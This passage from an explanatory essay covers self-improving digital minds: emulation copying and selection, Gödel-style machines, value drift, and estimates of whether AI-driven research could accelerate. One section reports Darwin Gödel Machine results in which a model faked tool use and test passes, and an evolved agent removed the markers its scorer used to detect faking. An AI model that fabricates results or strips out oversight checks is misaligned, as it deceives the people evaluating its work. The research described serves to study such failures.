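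| Rewriting code | Could speed up the simulation program, but not redesign the mind | Agents rewrite the program around a model, but not the model |
| Building a successor | Could do AI research as people do | Models do part of the work under human direction |

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that nobody can safely change one part of it. But evolution improved brains by trying variations without understanding them, and she points out that the owners of emulations could do the same.

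### Copying, testing and deleting emulations

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how this might work.

1. Save the emulation's complete state at regular intervals, and find the state in which it works best.
2. Make thousands or millions of copies of that state.
3. Train each copy differently, or alter its software to mimic the effect of a drug, a brain operation or a genetic change.
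4. Test the copies.
5. Use the best ones as the template for the next round, and delete the rest to free the computers.

Even without the third step, the method could be valuable. People get tired, bored and distracted, so their best hour is much better than their average one. For every short job, an owner could start a fresh copy from the best saved state and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

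The gain from a full round depends on how much the copies differ and how well the tests measure the differences. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of n copies should outperform the average by about

gain = r × z × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and z is the number of standard deviations by which the top score typically exceeds the average. The remaining factor, r, is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences rather than luck. For 1,000 copies, z is about 3.2, and for a million it is about 4.9. Suppose σ is 2 per cent of the average score and half the variation is luck. A round with 1,000 copies then gains about 3 per cent, while a round with a million gains about 5 per cent, for a thousand times the computing.

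If the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed, as Hanson argues, running the copies faster would not help an owner short of electricity. But shorter training would allow more rounds.

Shulman expects most altered copies to be mentally impaired or ill and a few to be improved. Some improvements would work only in the brain where the experimenters found them, while others might transfer to unrelated emulations. The procedure also requires emulations that accept being deleted, since a person who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape. The experimenters would therefore be selecting for unusual values before the first test.

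### A machine that changes itself only after a proof

Artificial minds could in principle change themselves much more carefully. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine that rewrites its code only when it can prove that the rewrite is beneficial. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with one program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its surroundings, and its utility function, which is a formula for how well it is doing. In the standard version, utility is the total reward the machine expects to receive from now until the end of its life, at time T:

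u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The second program systematically generates possible rewrites and tries to prove, for one of them, that

u(rewrite now) > u(leave the code alone)

As soon as the proof search succeeds, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. The value of leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine does not take a small gain now if waiting would be worth more.

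Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must therefore ignore some helpful rewrites because it cannot prove that they would help. It must also ignore rewrites whose proofs would take more time or memory than it has.

In practice, almost every useful change falls into this group. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a new testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help the agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained, and no one can realistically prove which will happen.

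### Changes kept after a test

The Darwin Gödel Machine evaluates changes to its code with tests instead of proofs. Its first agent was a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a small program that let the model run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. It used the logs of the parent's tests to propose one new feature, and the parent wrote that feature into a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempted ten programming tasks, and more if it did well. Every version that could still edit code entered the archive, including mediocre ones.

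On SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python programs, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The agents had learned to view selected lines instead of whole files, to replace a single phrase instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. Keeping mediocre agents helped, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off.

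Luck, or a close fit with the tasks used for selection, also raised the best agent's score. In Polyglot, a test with several programming languages, that agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks the system used for selection, but 30.7 per cent on the full set. The first agent had scored about 14 per cent on both.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues deliberately made the first agent very basic. The best one performed about as well as open agents that people designed by hand, but worse than the best commercial ones. One run took about two weeks. The gains carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19 per cent with the original program and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one.

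The language model never changed. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the model as an outside resource, separate from the code the agent can alter. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training program to produce a new model, but they left this out because training is expensive and complicated. The agents also could not change how the system chose parents or kept the archive.

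Later systems search more cleverly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, judges an agent by how well its descendants do as well as by its own score. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) mentions a proof that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's machine. Real systems can only estimate it from the descendants they have tested. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues let an agent learn from several of its attempts at once, or from another lineage's attempt at the same task. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a score of 78.3 per cent for a later system on 60 SWE-bench tasks. That system used a different language model, so the score does not show how much the search method contributed.

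The Darwin Gödel Machine used a procedure written by people to decide what to change next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable as well. They evolved agents on two tasks: predicting which research papers a conference had accepted, and writing reward formulas to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents began keeping records of their scores and notes on why earlier changes had worked or failed.

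The researchers then stopped changing the evolved procedures and used them to build agents for a new task, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, these agents' accuracy had risen from zero to 63 per cent, while agents built by the original procedure typically stayed at zero.

The zeros exaggerate this contrast, because the original agent failed by not giving its grades in the required format, and part of the gain came from correcting that. In a longer, 200-round test in which the procedures could keep changing, agents that started from the evolved versions reached 64 per cent and agents that started from scratch reached 61. With only five runs of each, that difference could easily be due to chance. The evolved procedures gave the agents a head start, but there is no good evidence that they led to a better final result.

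### Why a mind might protect its aims

Value drift is a change in what a mind aims at, through experience, copying, selection or editing. A mind that plans ahead has a reason to avoid it, because it judges every proposed change by its current aims. Suppose an agent wants only to plant trees. If an edit would make it want to paint fences instead, it would plant no more trees, so it has a reason to reject the edit even if it would be content as a fence-painter. Schmidhuber's machine also judges changes by its current aims, since it must prove that each rewrite increases utility as measured by its existing utility function.

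But an agent that cares about its aims might still gamble with them. Suppose an edit would make the tree-planter g times as productive, but has a probability q of replacing its aim with a useless one. If the agent wants to maximise the expected number of trees, it should accept whenever

q < 1 − 1/g

An agent that wants to plant trees should accept an edit that doubles its output if the risk of losing that aim is below 50 per cent. For a gain of 10 per cent, it should accept a risk of up to about 9 per cent. If it makes ten such edits, each with a 9 per cent risk, it has only a 39 per cent chance of still wanting to plant trees at the end. The expected number of trees is about the same as with no edits, because the agent is much more productive if its aim survives. The agent would be right by its own standard to accept each edit, but it would probably lose its original aim.

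Competition makes such gambles harder to refuse. Shulman describes a market in which emulations earn barely enough to pay for their hardware. A slightly more productive lineage could outbid the others for computers, so the others might have to adopt a profitable alteration even if it might drive them insane or change their values.

A mind might also change its copies' values to serve its own values. In Shulman's example, an emulation creates two copies and cares equally about both. Each copy may start out caring only about its own future, so the original would want to make them care about each other. People also sometimes want to change their own motives. An emulated person might want to be less jealous or more ambitious, and could try out the change much more easily than a biological person.

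### How selection changes aims anyway

Selection can change aims without any mind choosing the change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found a small example when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from faking work. When the model had a long record to read, it sometimes wrote out an imaginary test of its code and reported that everything had passed. The agent's program inserted special markers whenever the model really used a tool, and the scoring system lowered an agent's score if the model had copied those markers into its own text.

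After 150 rounds, one agent had partly solved the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another had scored a perfect 2 after only two changes in its lineage. It had been told to leave alone the markers that the scoring system used to detect fakes, but it removed them. The researchers had already hidden the detection code from the agents, because cheating was more common when they could see it.

This agent scored highest on the tests, so the system would have treated it as the best parent for further agents. It could have earned that score without any lasting wish to deceive people. The researchers caught the trick by examining the change in its code. In an emulation, a similar change might be spread across millions of synapses and be harder to find.

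In Shulman's procedure, experimenters could change motives by accident in the same way. Suppose ruthlessness correlates at 0.2 with test scores among the copies. If the experimenters choose the top scorer of 1,000 copies, it will on average be 0.65 standard deviations more ruthless than the rest (0.2 × 3.24). Five rounds with fresh variation would add up to more than three standard deviations. Copies of one person probably differ less than separate people do, so the change might be small at first, but it could happen without anyone measuring it.

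### Why the damage may be hard to see

Nobody knows which features of a brain make someone honest or kind, so testers would have to judge an altered emulation mostly by its behaviour. It would remember the original person's opinions and might repeat them sincerely even if its values had changed. Alcohol and lack of sleep can change people's judgement while leaving their memories and manner of speaking largely intact, and a slight loss of sympathy might be even less obvious. The emulation might not notice either, because it would assess the change using the faculties that had changed.

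A long series of successful tests would leave some doubt. If a copy behaves well in 1,000 staged situations, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it would misbehave in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar ones. If a million copies each made one important decision, up to about 3,000 of those decisions could still be bad. Real power may also affect a mind in ways that a staged situation does not.

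Some changes might appear only after years of learning. Fast hardware would help testers detect them, because a copy running at s = 1,000 could go through ten subjective years in less than four days. The testers would have to give the copy a believable life for those ten years.

Testers would have some advantages that employers and voters lack. They could repeat a test on a copy that had no memory of the first attempt, and compare altered copies with the original. Shulman adds that they could observe the emulation's software directly, which might reveal something even if they understood it poorly. Once they had found a saved state with motives they trusted, they could run copies from it and delete each one after a short period of work, before experience changed it. This would prevent some value drift, but everything the copies had learned since the save would be lost. An owner who wanted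 the copies to improve would have to keep some changes and accept the risk of drift.

### Whether emulated people would be a safer start

An unaltered emulation would begin with human motives. Salamon argues that we therefore understand emulations better in advance than artificial minds, whose possible aims vary far more than those of people or even animals. Societies already have laws and customs for dealing with people, and could prepare more before the first emulation existed. Shulman suggests selecting and testing early emulations for benevolence, in the hope that later ones would inherit it.

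Salamon also argues that emulations could provide time to make artificial minds safe. She says that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If a country had a similar lead in emulation and could run its emulated researchers at s = 1,000, those researchers would have four thousand subjective years to work on safety. They could also watch experimental AI programs closely, since an hour of a program's running time would seem to them like six weeks. But each researcher would need about a gigawatt of power even on the lowest estimate, and experiments on large AI models would run no faster than before.

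The same speed would help emulated researchers build dangerous systems. Salamon accepts that emulation would not be a stable end point, since emulated people could design artificial minds faster than biological people. She argues that it might be a better intermediate stage on the way to artificial minds.

Human motives include those of tyrants and war criminals, and Salamon acknowledged this with a picture of marching soldiers. A March 2019 workshop on the subject, held by the brain emulation organisation the Carboncopies Foundation, began with a similar worry. According to Wiley's (2019) summary, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, the foundation's founder, Randal Koene, asked whether one emulated person with bad intentions could gain overwhelming power. A dictator today grows old and depends on officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. An emulated dictator could fill those jobs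 with copies, which nobody in people's long experience of one another has been able to do.

The first emulations might also be unusual people. Existing methods of mapping every synapse require cutting up the brain, so early volunteers would have to be dying, already dead and preserved, or exceptionally willing to take risks. Those who agreed to have their copies altered and deleted would be even more unusual.

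At the workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, suggested that some very capable emulations might not be quite human, and that giving up part of one's humanity might bring some other advantage. If so, starting from a human mind would protect people less with each round of improvement. Tallinn also doubted that emulation could help people keep up with AI, and compared the attempt to helping horses compete with cars.

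### Whether brain research would produce dangerous AI first

Emulation needs powerful computers, detailed brain images and an understanding of how neurons work. Salamon notes that progress in any of these could also speed up brain-like AI. Koene and Anders Sandberg discussed this danger at the workshop and concluded that emulation research would not necessarily help AI developers much. Researchers might reproduce what a brain's small parts do, as in Hanson's account, without discovering the general methods it uses to think.

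Opponents of emulation research reply that researchers would first learn to emulate particular cells, small circuits and some kinds of learning. AI developers could use results from any of these stages long before anyone had copied a whole person. On this view, a completed project might be very valuable, but one that stopped halfway would have given AI developers new methods without producing a human mind to help control the resulting AI.

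Researchers might also use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain, adjusting the unknown parts of a model until it performed well. Parts that work are easier to find than the ones a particular person's brain uses. The model might therefore behave like that person for a minute but learn in an inhuman way, and its values could move further from the person's as it gained experience.

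Learning is the hardest problem for Koene and Sandberg's view. An emulation whose synapses never changed would be nearly useless, so a successful project would have to reproduce the rules by which synapses change. Those rules are also what AI developers would most like to know. The rules might still be of little use outside the brain, because they depend on its chemistry and because artificial systems already learn well by other methods. So far, brain emulation is a tiny field compared with AI, and there is little sign that its results have affected the most capable AI systems.

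The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who also spoke at the workshop, thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and preferred systems engineered for the purpose. Engineers can design such a system to be easier to inspect and modify than a brain. But that advantage is smaller for today's language models, because their abilities come from billions of learned weights that people cannot read directly. Developers can test and retrain these models extensively, but they have no human original to compare them with.

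Artificial minds may also arrive long before emulations, given Sandberg's median date of 2064 for human emulation. One real-time emulation would need thousands of chips, which could instead run many copies of an AI model, so an emulation would be attractive mainly for work that required a particular person's judgement or values. Governments could halt AI development to give emulation time to catch up, but on current forecasts the halt might have to last decades. AI that was much better than people at neuroscience might shorten the wait, but by then the world would already have the artificial minds that emulations were supposed to make safe.

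## Whether self-improvement would speed itself up

A digital mind that improves itself once has gained something, but the third premise claims more than that. Each improvement has to make the next one easier or quicker to find. The oldest version of this argument concerns speed alone. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff set it out in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose researchers need 18 months to make computers twice as fast. If the researchers are digital minds running on those computers, the next doubling still takes 18 months of subjective time, but only nine months of clock time. The one after that takes four and a half months, and the whole series adds up to

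18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

In theory, the computers become infinitely fast after three years, but that would require the twenty-first doubling to take 45 seconds, including the time to make and install the chips.

If chip-making instead takes up a fifth of the original 18 months and can't be sped up, every doubling takes 3.6 months plus the thinking time, which halves with each doubling.

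| | Digital researchers, no fixed delay | Digital researchers, 3.6 months of chip-making | Researchers who stay at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second doubling | 9 months | 10.8 months | 18 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.1 months | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| Time to become 1,000 times faster | 3 years | 5.4 years | 15 years |
| Time to become 1,000,000 times faster | 3 years | 8.4 years | 30 years |

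With the chip-making delay, computing speed eventually grows about tenfold a year, compared with about 60 per cent a year at human speed. The faster growth is still exponential, so computing speed never becomes infinite. The table also ignores the limits on heat and size that an emulation would reach long before a millionfold speedup.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves a general version of this result. He calls the time one cycle of the loop takes the generation time. Growth can reach infinity by a particular date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If it has a fixed minimum, growth can't do this even if the improvements get bigger with every cycle, although it could still be faster than any exponential. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to actually become infinite. The practical question is how far such growth could go before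 something stopped it.

New generations of software can arrive sooner than new generations of chips, because a company can put a better AI model to work on research as soon as it is ready. But training runs can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Developers can avoid some of that wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. Emulations could also speed up the program that simulates them, but they would probably need new chips to run much faster.

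### Becoming faster and becoming more intelligent

In a 2010 paper on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished a speed explosion, like the one in the table, from an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent successor. Either could happen without the other. A speed explosion alone might produce minds that think as today's researchers do, but much faster, and an intelligence explosion could in principle happen on computers that never got faster.

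Chalmers thought gains in speed and intelligence would work well together. In his example, each machine designs a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. After ten generations, the machines would be about a thousand times as fast as the first and 2.6 times as intelligent. But nobody has a scale for measuring whether one mind is 2.6 times as intelligent as another, which makes any prediction about an intelligence explosion hard to test.

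Bostrom (2009) described a machine that might go through such a series, each cycle faster than the last, in weeks or hours. In his 2014 book, he expressed the speed of the process as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing without assumptions about how the two quantities will change. Suppose a system does all its own research, and its optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential, and if it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear.

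Bostrom expected a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence to take between minutes and years, though he did not rule out decades. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on this part of the book, lists his reasons for thinking that recalcitrance (the difficulty of making a system more intelligent) might be low. For example, a new AI could read the whole internet, or its owners could buy it more hardware. He thought that once the first emulation worked, the task would shift from scanning brains to changing software, which would probably make emulations easier to improve until the easy changes ran out.

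A commenter on the post objects that reading the internet and buying hardware are one-off gains, which developers would probably have used up before their AI reached human level. This was a good prediction about reading, since today's language models learn from much of the internet before they can do anything useful.

The post also gives an example of a weak feedback loop. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spent 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05 per cent of their time, so Google would make its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. The loop matters only if the system does a large share of the work of improving itself. Bostrom calls the point at which it does most of that work the "crossover".

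### The returns to research

Economists have replaced recalcitrance with a number they can try to measure. This number, the returns parameter r, is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. More efficient software does the same work with less computing power, so if AI systems do the research, a company can run more of them on the same chips.

Suppose a company's AI researchers have done 100 researcher-years of work, and then do 100 more. If r is 1, efficiency doubles, so the company can run twice as many researchers. Doubling the total again takes 200 researcher-years, which the larger workforce finishes in the same time as the previous 100. If r is 2, efficiency quadruples and the 200 researcher-years take half as long. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises only 1.4 times, so they take 1.4 times as long. So progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows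 if it is below.

Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the research effort. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, allowing for duplicated work. If AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, and r equals λ/β. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

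Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, based on earlier estimates, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months. This assumes that AI has fully automated the research and that neither computing power nor data runs short.

Small differences in r matter a lot. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares its own estimate of r with several others. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho based theirs on chess programs. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, writing for the research organisation Forethought, used computer vision. Ho and Parker Whitfill used both computer vision and language models. The table's last column gives the time nine doublings of software efficiency would take if the first takes four and a half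 months, AI does all the research and β is 1.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range | Nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 68 months |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 34 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 25 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 22 months |
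| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 10 months |

Only the last range lies entirely above 1. It comes from the most relevant field, but its method could make it too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which may not match the work done inside AI companies. Computing budgets also grew quickly in the years they studied, so some of the gains they attribute to better software may have depended on more hardware. That would make their r too high for a loop running on a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low.

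Tadepalli objects to the standard equation because it treats enough weak researchers as equal to one excellent one. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the person who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

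Both kinds of return have to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew 200,000 random combinations of his inputs, both exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He bases the capability figure on METR's time horizons, and assumes that a model can do all research tasks up to a certain length and none beyond it. Research tasks also differ in how clearly anyone can define or check them, so the figure may be too high. The efficiency figure depends mostly on how fast AI software is becoming more efficient, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

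### Whether experiments would run short of computing power

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which uses a lot of computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's models. Those researchers would produce far more ideas than the available chips could test. Emulated researchers would make the chip shortage worse, since each would occupy thousands of chips.

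Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, as a measure of how well thinking can replace experiments. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce computing by designing better experiments. Below 1, scarce computing limits research however many researchers there are, and the self-improvement loop could accelerate only if progress would also accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

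The two models gave opposite results. In the first, which counts raw computing power, the elasticity is 2.58. In the second, which counts how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest AI models, it is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in this framework, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest AI models grew so quickly that experiments at nearly their size became more expensive.

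The data cannot settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

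The dispute is now about how large the experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that AI might find better ways to do this. But small experiments may miss the improvements that matter most. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software for the initial training of language models has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of the best new methods may therefore help only with more hardware. Or researchers may have looked for methods suited to large computers because they expected to have them, and would have found others if their hardware had stopped growing.

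### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad made a broader case against accelerating self-improvement in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). As he describes it, the hypothesis is that artificial agents will become able to improve their own intelligence, that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and that they will end up orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists him among the critics who think arguments for the hypothesis rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt those assumptions.

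Long periods of accelerating growth are rare, so anyone who predicts one needs unusually strong evidence. The estimates of r do not meet that standard, since most of their ranges include values below 1. But rapid growth in AI software is not in itself an extraordinary claim. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The claim that automated research would make such growth accelerate still needs evidence.

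Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. His best-known example is Moore's law, the rule that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Even so, r was high, at about 5, because the number of components doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times. That figure reflects spending on equipment as well as people, and r for people alone would be lower. But better chips did little to increase the number of researchers, whereas better AI software can directly increase the automated workforce.

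His third objection is that a single slow input can hold back the whole process. This is the strongest of the five, because nobody knows whether computing power for experiments is such an input. On tasks AI cannot yet do, Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and other economists in which growth still explodes if automation spreads fast enough. The model shows this is possible, but there are no good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

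Physical limits, Thorstad's fourth reason, must eventually end the acceleration. Chan and colleagues agree that r has to fall below 1 at some point. But that doesn't show the limit is close. If software could improve a thousandfold before reaching it, people might be in serious danger well before growth stopped.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Good evidence supports this, including the tests in which each tenfold increase in computing added about the same number of points to a model's score. But equal gains in score need not have equal effects on research. The next few points might let a model finish whole projects it could not finish before, and research output could then rise much faster than the score.

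Thorstad also thinks the positive arguments are too weak to overcome these doubts. Chalmers relied on the claim that a more intelligent designer can design proportionately more intelligent systems, and compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replied that differences among people are little evidence of whether the same proportion would hold repeatedly, far outside the human range. He is right, which is why measurements of present AI research are more useful than comparisons with Turing.

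### AI's part in AI research in 2026

Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Leading a task means completing it with only high-level human supervision. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

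Despite this increase, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible because, by Amdahl's law, even if Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest continued at its old speed, the whole would go only 1.35 times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the main constraint at the company.

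OpenAI's figures show that its use of AI in research has grown quickly. In a chart that Willison reproduces, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The share of OpenAI's research computing that went to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July. Researchers presumably found the agents useful, but these figures measure what goes into research, and progress may not have sped up at the same rate.

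One test suggests that it is much harder for AI agents to improve code that experts have already worked on. METR based the test on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. It gave six AI models a highly optimised version of the code and up to $10,000 each to improve it further. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. METR estimates, very roughly, that people need 16 hours and $2,500 to speed up training by 1 per cent, so $10,000 would buy a speedup of about 4 per cent.

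Mythos Preview's much larger speedup of Anthropic's test code depended partly on how inefficient that code already was. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots in an orchard that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. On this account, a new AI model brings a burst of improvements, which ends when it has made all the improvements it can. Progress accelerates only if those improvements help to build a model that can make harder ones, and do so faster each time.

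Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to test whether the whole loop is strong enough for software progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure a model's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and find that the loop is strong enough if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. A tenfold gain in software efficiency adds about 15 points, and 15 gains of 15 per cent, continuously compounded, make research roughly ten times more productive. Below that rate, each gain in efficiency produces a proportionally smaller gain in research productivity, and progress slows unless more people or computing power make up the difference.

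Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual figure. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. Anthropic's engineers reported that they were about four times as productive with AI, and a fourfold increase over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. To reach 15 per cent, they would have needed to become about nine times as productive. The researchers concluded that feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, and they think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

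The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain, because it is based on software efficiency and research effort both tripling each year, which makes r equal to 1. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If research effort only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9 per cent. But research effort has probably grown faster since companies began using so many agents, which would raise the threshold again. The conclusion depends heavily on how fast AI software is improving, which is also the most important unknown in Tadepalli's model.

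The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point now adds more to research than it did a few years ago, because AI has only recently become able to do whole research tasks. Two of them wrote in a separate note (METR 2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They gave several reasons why one might fade, including shortages of data and computing, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

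If progress did accelerate, it might do so only in some abilities. Agents improve fastest at tasks with quick and reliable checks, such as mathematics and making code run faster, and those abilities might be enough to sustain self-improvement. The same systems could remain ordinary at persuasion or planning a factory because they would have too little data to practise on. They would be very different from the general superintelligence that Good and Bostrom describe, but could still be dangerous, since success at breaking into computers is also quick to check.

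## Losing work and income to faster minds

People could lose their jobs to digital minds even if self-improvement never accelerated. Hanson's 1994 argument requires only one skilled emulation that is cheap to run and willing to be copied.

His example is an emulated contract lawyer. Suppose someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without her possessions or job. She might agree if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers earn far more than an emulation costs to run, the copy could even borrow the money for its hardware and repay it from its wages. Both lawyers could then choose to be copied again. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so the wage keeps falling until it reaches the lowest level at which any emulated contract lawyer is still willing to make copies.

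Most emulated people might refuse to copy themselves on these terms, but a few who agreed would be enough to lower wages, unless they could conspire to keep them high. Many human lawyers would then lose their work. There would be more contract lawyers than ever, but a large share of them would be copies of one woman.

### What a copied lawyer would earn

Hanson described the resulting wage as a sum of three costs in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* Put as an hourly rate, it is

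wage = c + T/(n × H) + p

Here c is the hourly cost of running the hardware, T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, n is the number of copies, and H is the number of hours each copy works. The last term, p, is the extra payment needed to get two productive emulations to compete for that kind of work.

Suppose the hardware for each copy costs 50 cents an hour, training costs $1 million in total, and each copy works 2,000 hours. A single emulation would have to charge $500 an hour to recover the cost of training, so it could not undercut a human lawyer who charges $100. With a thousand copies, training adds only 50 cents an hour to the cost of each, and with a million it adds a twentieth of a cent. If p is small, competition brings the wage down from $100 to little more than 50 cents. At that wage, a person who needs $20,000 a year to live would have to work about 40,000 hours,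 more than four times the 8,760 hours in a year.

An emulation that worked eight hours a day and rested for sixteen would need three hours of hardware for every hour of work, so it would have to earn at least $1.50 per hour worked. Hanson expects most workers to be short-lived copies that work for a few hours and then either end or retire to run at a slower speed, which costs less.

The 50 cents is only an assumption. On present hardware, even the lowest estimate of the power an emulation needs implies about $100 of electricity an hour to run one at human speed. Copying emulations could not push wages much below that, and most people would keep their jobs. Artificial minds are already cheaper than that. GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $15 to $18 an hour on four of its successful attempts at the Erdős conjectures, far less than a mathematician costs, though the model could not do a mathematician's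 whole job.

### Copying, cheapness and speed

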